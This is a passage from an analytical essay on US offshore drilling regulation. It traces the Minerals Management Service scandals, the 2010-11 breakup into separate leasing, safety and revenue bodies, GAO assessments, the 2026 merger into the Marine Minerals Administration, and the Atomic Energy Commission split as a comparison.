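The misconduct in the royalty office was closer to regulatory capture. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff of an office near Denver had accepted gifts from oil companies. Some had also used drugs or had sex with people from the industry. The office did not inspect rigs. It sold oil that companies handed over in place of cash royalties, so favouritism there would have cost the government money. A 2010 investigation of an inspection office in Louisiana is more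 relevant to safety, because it found that an inspector had checked a company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company.

The episodes are much better evidence of industry influence and political pressure for production than of a wish to protect royalties. Revenue probably made both harder to resist, because an official who approved a well quickly could also cite the income as a reason.

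### The split of 2010 and 2011

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service in May 2010. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalties that October. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections. According to the Interior Department's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*, the revenue office reported to the assistant secretary for budget and management, while the leasing and safety bureaus both reported to the assistant secretary for land and minerals.

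The commission thought this did not protect safety enough. It wanted Congress to create an independent safety agency inside the department, funded by fees from oil companies. The president would appoint an engineer or other technical expert to lead it for five or six years, with the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* describes bills to reorganise that service. The House passed one in July 2010, but the Senate did not, so the new structure rested on the secretary's orders.

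The safety bureau started slowly. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that it still investigated accidents under procedures from before the disaster. In 2012, the bureau began developing a way to identify the riskiest production facilities, but it halted the trial in 2016 because the risk model was not useful enough and inspectors had unclear instructions. According to GAO, headquarters had not made good use of advice from experienced regional staff. GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government activities in February 2017.

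By 2021 GAO considered the restructuring complete, after a programme of more than 180 actions, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. The bureau had met the auditors' standards after a decade of reorganisation. Those standards concerned management, such as whether the bureau had written procedures and carried out its plans, so meeting them does not prove that drilling had become safer.

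A newer review, GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (November 2026), again found problems. It criticises the 1997 rules for companies' oil spill plans. BSEE began trying to update the rules soon after its creation, but its proposal had stalled inside the Interior Department. The bureau had met its target for one important kind of unannounced spill exercise only once in seven years. Its staff had shrunk, and it had carried out fewer checks since 2019.

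### Did accidents become rarer?

The commission counted 79 accidents between 1996 and 2009 in which companies lost control of a well in the US part of the Gulf, or 5.6 a year. When BSEE proposed stricter well-control rules in 2015, it reported eight such accidents in US offshore waters in 2013 and seven in 2014. The split therefore did not quickly reduce the number of accidents, though two years are a small sample and the counts do not measure severity.

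The absence of another spill as large as Deepwater Horizon's in US waters is weak evidence that the reforms worked. In roughly 65 years of offshore drilling up to 2010, there was one spill of that size. If the risk was 1 in 65 each year and the reforms changed nothing, there would still have been a 79% chance of no such spill in the next 15 years. Deepwater drilling had probably raised the risk above that by 2010, which would make the absence of another such spill somewhat stronger evidence.

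Injury figures are a poor test too. The commission noted that the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling among comparable countries but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies left many injuries unreported. A better regulator might therefore record more injuries at first.

Even a clear improvement would be hard to credit to the split, because the government also introduced safety management rules, stronger standards for the valves that seal a well in an emergency, and checks by outside experts. The combined agency issued the first safety management rule a year before leasing and inspection were separated.

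### Leasing and safety reunited in 2026

On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order merging BOEM and BSEE into the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Interior Department kept the revenue office separate to avoid conflicts of interest over revenue, according to the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*. The new agency's director has nine months to settle its structure, so the transition was still under way in early December.

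The department argues that having two bureaus meant duplicate managers and computer systems, and that many of their staff already shared offices. An outside review gives this some support, finding that the bureaus relied heavily on each other, although it backed keeping BSEE independent, according to Petroleum News. Energy lawyer Jim Noe sees the merger as a long-discussed attempt at efficiency that did not come from industry pressure, according to Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026).

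The Interior Department also argues that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies, not the organisation of MMS. That is right about the immediate causes of the blowout, but the commission also called for "fundamental reform" of the regulators' structure and considered even the 2010 plan too weak.

Keeping the revenue office separate removes only part of the financial conflict. That office collects what companies owe, but the leasing staff hold the auctions, where the prospect of strict inspections can lower bids. The merged agency now runs both the auctions and the inspections, much as the Commerce Department both holds Intel's shares and issues export licences. When there were two bureaus, a dispute between leasing and safety officials had to go to someone above both. Now a single director can settle it inside the agency, where Congress and the public are less likely to hear of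 it.

The new agency has fewer people to do more work. Saving Seafood (2026) reports that the two bureaus together employed 1,500 people under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, and that the administration has proposed cutting that to 874. The agency will also supervise the country's first offshore mining. In 2025 the department carried out about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures. It was responsible for nearly 1,300 offshore structures, which works out to about nine inspections each, though the total does not measure how thorough they were. Two days before the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to investigate whether the merger would weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Rep. Jared Huffman's office.

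In August the Interior Department proposed easing the 2016 safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The president's energy policy explains the proposal better than the merger does, although the department presented it as consistent with the merger order. This was the Trump administration's second attempt to roll back the requirements (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*), and it made the first while leasing and safety were still in separate bureaus.

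### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress had divided an agency for a similar reason in 1974. For 20 years the Atomic Energy Commission had both encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and licensed the stations. Critics thought it played down doubts about reactor safety, including its own scientists' doubts about emergency cooling. Its conflict of interest came more from wanting the industry to succeed than from wanting income. Congress gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

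This split has lasted longer than the one in offshore oil, partly because Congress wrote it into law, so an energy secretary cannot reverse it with an order. The five nuclear commissioners also have fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the earlier wish to promote nuclear power still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the Atomic Energy Commission as regulator. Many of its staff had come from the old agency, and a new name and chain of command did not by themselves change how they judged risk.

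### Who still weighs the income against the risk

The president chooses the people in charge of leasing, safety and revenue, whichever agency inspects the rigs. Scott Angelle, who ran BSEE from 2017 to 2021, had spoken at a 2010 rally against the drilling moratorium and said it was time to "quit punishing innocent American workers", according to the Center for Public Integrity. In 2019 his bureau loosened parts of its own well-control rule. GAO's favourable assessment covers the same period, so the bureau became better managed while its rules became less strict. Fixed terms offer only limited protection from a president. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the end of his term.

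Congress also has an interest in both production and safety. Under a 2006 law, four Gulf states receive 37.5% of the income from many offshore leases, up to a yearly limit. Their senators and representatives therefore have a reason to want more drilling, whichever agency employs the inspectors, although their coasts would suffer most from a spill. Congress also sets the inspectors' budget. The commission hoped to make the inspectors less dependent on Congress by funding regulation with fees from oil companies, as fees from telephone companies fund the Federal Communications Commission.

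The White House budget office forecasts what lease sales will earn and reviews the cost of proposed safety rules. It sided with the companies on accident reporting. Separating leasing from inspection would not have helped, because a separate safety bureau would have had to send its proposal to the same office. Independent commissions such as the nuclear regulator used to be exempt from this review, but an executive order extended it to them in February 2025.
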